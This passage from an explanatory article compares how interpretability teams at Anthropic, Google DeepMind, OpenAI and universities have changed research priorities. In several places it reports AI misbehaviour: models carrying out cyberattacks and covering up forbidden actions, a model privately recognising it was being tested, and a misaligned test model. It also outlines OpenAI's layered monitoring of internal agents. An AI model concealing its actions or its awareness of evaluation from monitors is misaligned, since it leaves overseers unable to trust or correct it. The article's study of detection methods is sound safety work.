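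The second reason is that models have already caused trouble outside the laboratory. Lindsey mentions cyberattacks on real people and systems, and models trying to cover up things they were not allowed to do. Anthropic then has to find out what happened and explain it to the public. The explanation often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, which may not be clear from a log of its actions. Lindsey also says that training models to behave well "often generalizes poorly", so the team wants to predict what a model will learn from its training before it misbehaves somewhere new.

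In April 2025 Amodei set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. The change may support that goal, even though it looks at first like a retreat from it. A developer could detect a model's faults without fully understanding its mechanism, just as a doctor can detect a disease without understanding the whole body. A team that looks for faults is arguably closer to the 2027 goal than one that is trying to label every part of the network.

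Anthropic has made some progress of this kind with the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026. It turns a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. Its two parts both start as copies of the model under study.

1. The first part receives a list of numbers recording the model's activity at one point and writes a description of it.
2. The second part sees only that description and tries to rebuild the numbers.
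3. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the original ones, so descriptions that leave out important information do worse.

In its pre-release checks of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used this method to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. In a separate exercise with a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents that used the method were better at finding what was wrong than agents that didn't, and they sometimes succeeded even without seeing the model's training data.

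The descriptions could still be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the training doesn't directly reward a description for being true or easy to understand. In principle, training could produce a private code between the two parts, in which an innocent-looking phrase stands for something else. The researchers therefore checked their main findings with other methods. Anyone relying on the tool to explain a refused loan would have to do the same.

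None of this shows how close Anthropic is to its goal, because nobody outside the company can say what "most model problems" means. Even if Anthropic published the share of planted flaws that its investigators found, that would not be enough, because the figure leaves out false alarms. Investigators who found 45 of 50 flaws but also raised 200 false alarms would have detected most of the problems, but few people would call them reliable.

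Work that takes 6 to 18 months from December 2026 to become useful will be ready between June 2027 and June 2028, so some of it will miss even the end of 2027. And if new models keep getting better at reasoning silently, Anthropic's tools will have to improve just to detect the same share of faults. Amodei predicted that a full "MRI for AI" would arrive between 2030 and 2035, and the change of priorities doesn't contradict that. But fewer people at Anthropic are now working on the understanding that such a scan might need.

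### OpenAI does both

OpenAI's position is harder to summarise and has to be inferred from its publications. In November 2025, it published work on models with most of their connections removed, which is among the most ambitious recent attempts to explain complete mechanisms. When OpenAI announced that work, it described mechanistic interpretability as less immediately useful so far than reading a model's chain of thought, but potentially more complete. The company therefore seems to treat full explanation as a long-term goal and chain-of-thought reading as the more useful tool for now.

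OpenAI also uses simple interpretability tools in its daily operations. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors agents that work inside it. Probes on the agents' internal activity form the first layer, followed by a model that reviews suspicious behaviour, an agent that investigates it, a further automated investigation, and a human response. This approach is similar to what the teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind now recommend, although OpenAI adopted it without publicly renouncing the older goal.

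### Why the teams changed direction

Critics might suspect that commercial pressure pushed the researchers away from basic science. The researchers cite disappointing results from older methods and urgent safety problems. All three explanations could be true, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Commercial pressure | Teams choose problems that threaten sales or reputation, and stay away from basic research even when it starts to look promising |
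| Disappointing results | Researchers with nothing to sell change direction too, and teams return to full reverse-engineering if a better method appears |
| Urgent safety problems | Effort follows dangerous incidents and the loss of readable reasoning, including problems that no customer would notice |

Nanda and colleagues raise the commercial explanation themselves. They say they don't need to prove themselves useful to Google and have a lot of freedom to pursue what they think will matter in the long run. Their denial is weak evidence, since employees could hardly say otherwise in public. Commercial pressure can also shape research without anyone noticing, if managers hire people who like practical problems or give them more computing power.

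Better evidence comes from people outside the companies. Nanda and colleagues credit several of them with making similar arguments earlier, including Stephen Casper of MIT and Buck Shlegeris, who runs the non-profit Redwood Research, neither of whom was trying to make Gemini more profitable. The team also published its poor results with sparse autoencoders before it announced the change, as one would expect if those results helped cause it. Disappointment is therefore a well-supported explanation for Google DeepMind's change, together with the arrival of models worth studying in new ways.

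For Anthropic, the published reasons point more towards urgency. Its models have been involved in real incidents, and their reasoning is becoming harder to read. But urgency is also hardest to separate from commercial pressure here. A company whose agent attacks somebody's computers has a safety problem and a business problem, and would probably investigate for either reason. Misuse also creates both problems. Two of the people who signed Google DeepMind's announcement, János Kramár and Josh Engels, also led the work on Gemini's cyberattack probes, which serve both safety and commercial purposes.

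The commercial explanation would be stronger if the teams kept neglecting faults that hurt only outsiders, such as a lending model's use of an applicant's neighbourhood. Strauss and colleagues found that companies had largely stopped publishing on bias, which fits that pattern. However, their data end in March 2025, before most of these changes, and cover far more than interpretability.

The best evidence would come from inside the companies. Critics would be right if managers rejected basic research because it would not help a product, but disappointing results would be the better explanation if researchers abandoned the same projects after failed experiments, while they still had the staff and computing to continue. Companies could publish a list of discontinued projects, with the reasons for stopping each one, without revealing anything valuable to rivals.

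Cammarata's claim that most neurons were readable all along may provide a more public test. If other researchers confirm it, full reverse-engineering will look much more feasible than it did in 2025, and teams that left because the methods were failing should regain interest. Teams that left because models are dangerous now, or because they were under pressure to produce something useful by next quarter, might reasonably stay where they are. The test could therefore weaken the explanation that teams left out of disappointment, but it would not distinguish between the other two explanations.

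### What universities reward

If companies are moving away from basic research, universities could take it on, but their incentives don't reliably produce useful explanations either. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at universities, argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that academic publishing gives researchers too little reason to show that their findings help anyone.

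They call research *actionable* if it leads somebody to make a decision about a model that they would not otherwise have made. They judge this by how precisely the researchers describe the action and how well they have tested it. A paper that ends with the claim that its findings "could inform safety research" scores low on both. A paper scores high on both if it identifies which pattern a bank should remove from its lending model and shows that removing it stops the model from using neighbourhoods without making other decisions worse.

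Journals and conferences often accept interpretability papers that introduce a new method, but reviewers may dismiss a paper that applies a known method to a practical problem as "merely engineering". A doctoral student who needs publications to get a job therefore has more reason to invent another kind of sparse autoencoder than to check whether an existing one can help a bank.

Orgad and colleagues think other areas of machine learning suffer less from this because researchers there have to beat earlier results on standard tests. Someone who claims to have a better image classifier, for example, can show that it makes fewer mistakes. Interpretability has no agreed tests of this kind, so a researcher can publish a new explanation of a model without showing that it is better than the old one. When researchers do compare methods, as with AxBench, simpler ones such as prompting often do better.

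The direct evidence for their complaint is modest. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers drew criticism from at least one reviewer for not being actionable enough. That is a lot for a workshop on the subject, but nearly four-fifths of the papers escaped this criticism. An earlier study they cite found that other researchers do use interpretability papers, mostly for ideas, but seldom credit them with changing how they train or test a model. Ideas can take years to become useful, so the scarcity of such changes is weaker evidence of failure than it first appears.

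Academics lack access to closed models, which makes the problem worse. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that Google DeepMind gives them large advantages, including access to frontier models, the models' training data and plenty of computing power.

The proposed government grants for interpretability research at universities may produce more methods that nobody tests if those universities promote people for novel methods. A funder could ask applicants to name a decision that their research might change and to compare their method with a simple alternative. Orgad and colleagues would not require this of every project, because they consider exploratory work essential.

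That exception matters now that teams at two leading companies have moved towards quicker results. If public funders also required everything they fund to have an immediate use, the slow attempt to understand a whole model would depend on a few start-ups, OpenAI's continued interest, and researchers willing to risk their careers on it.
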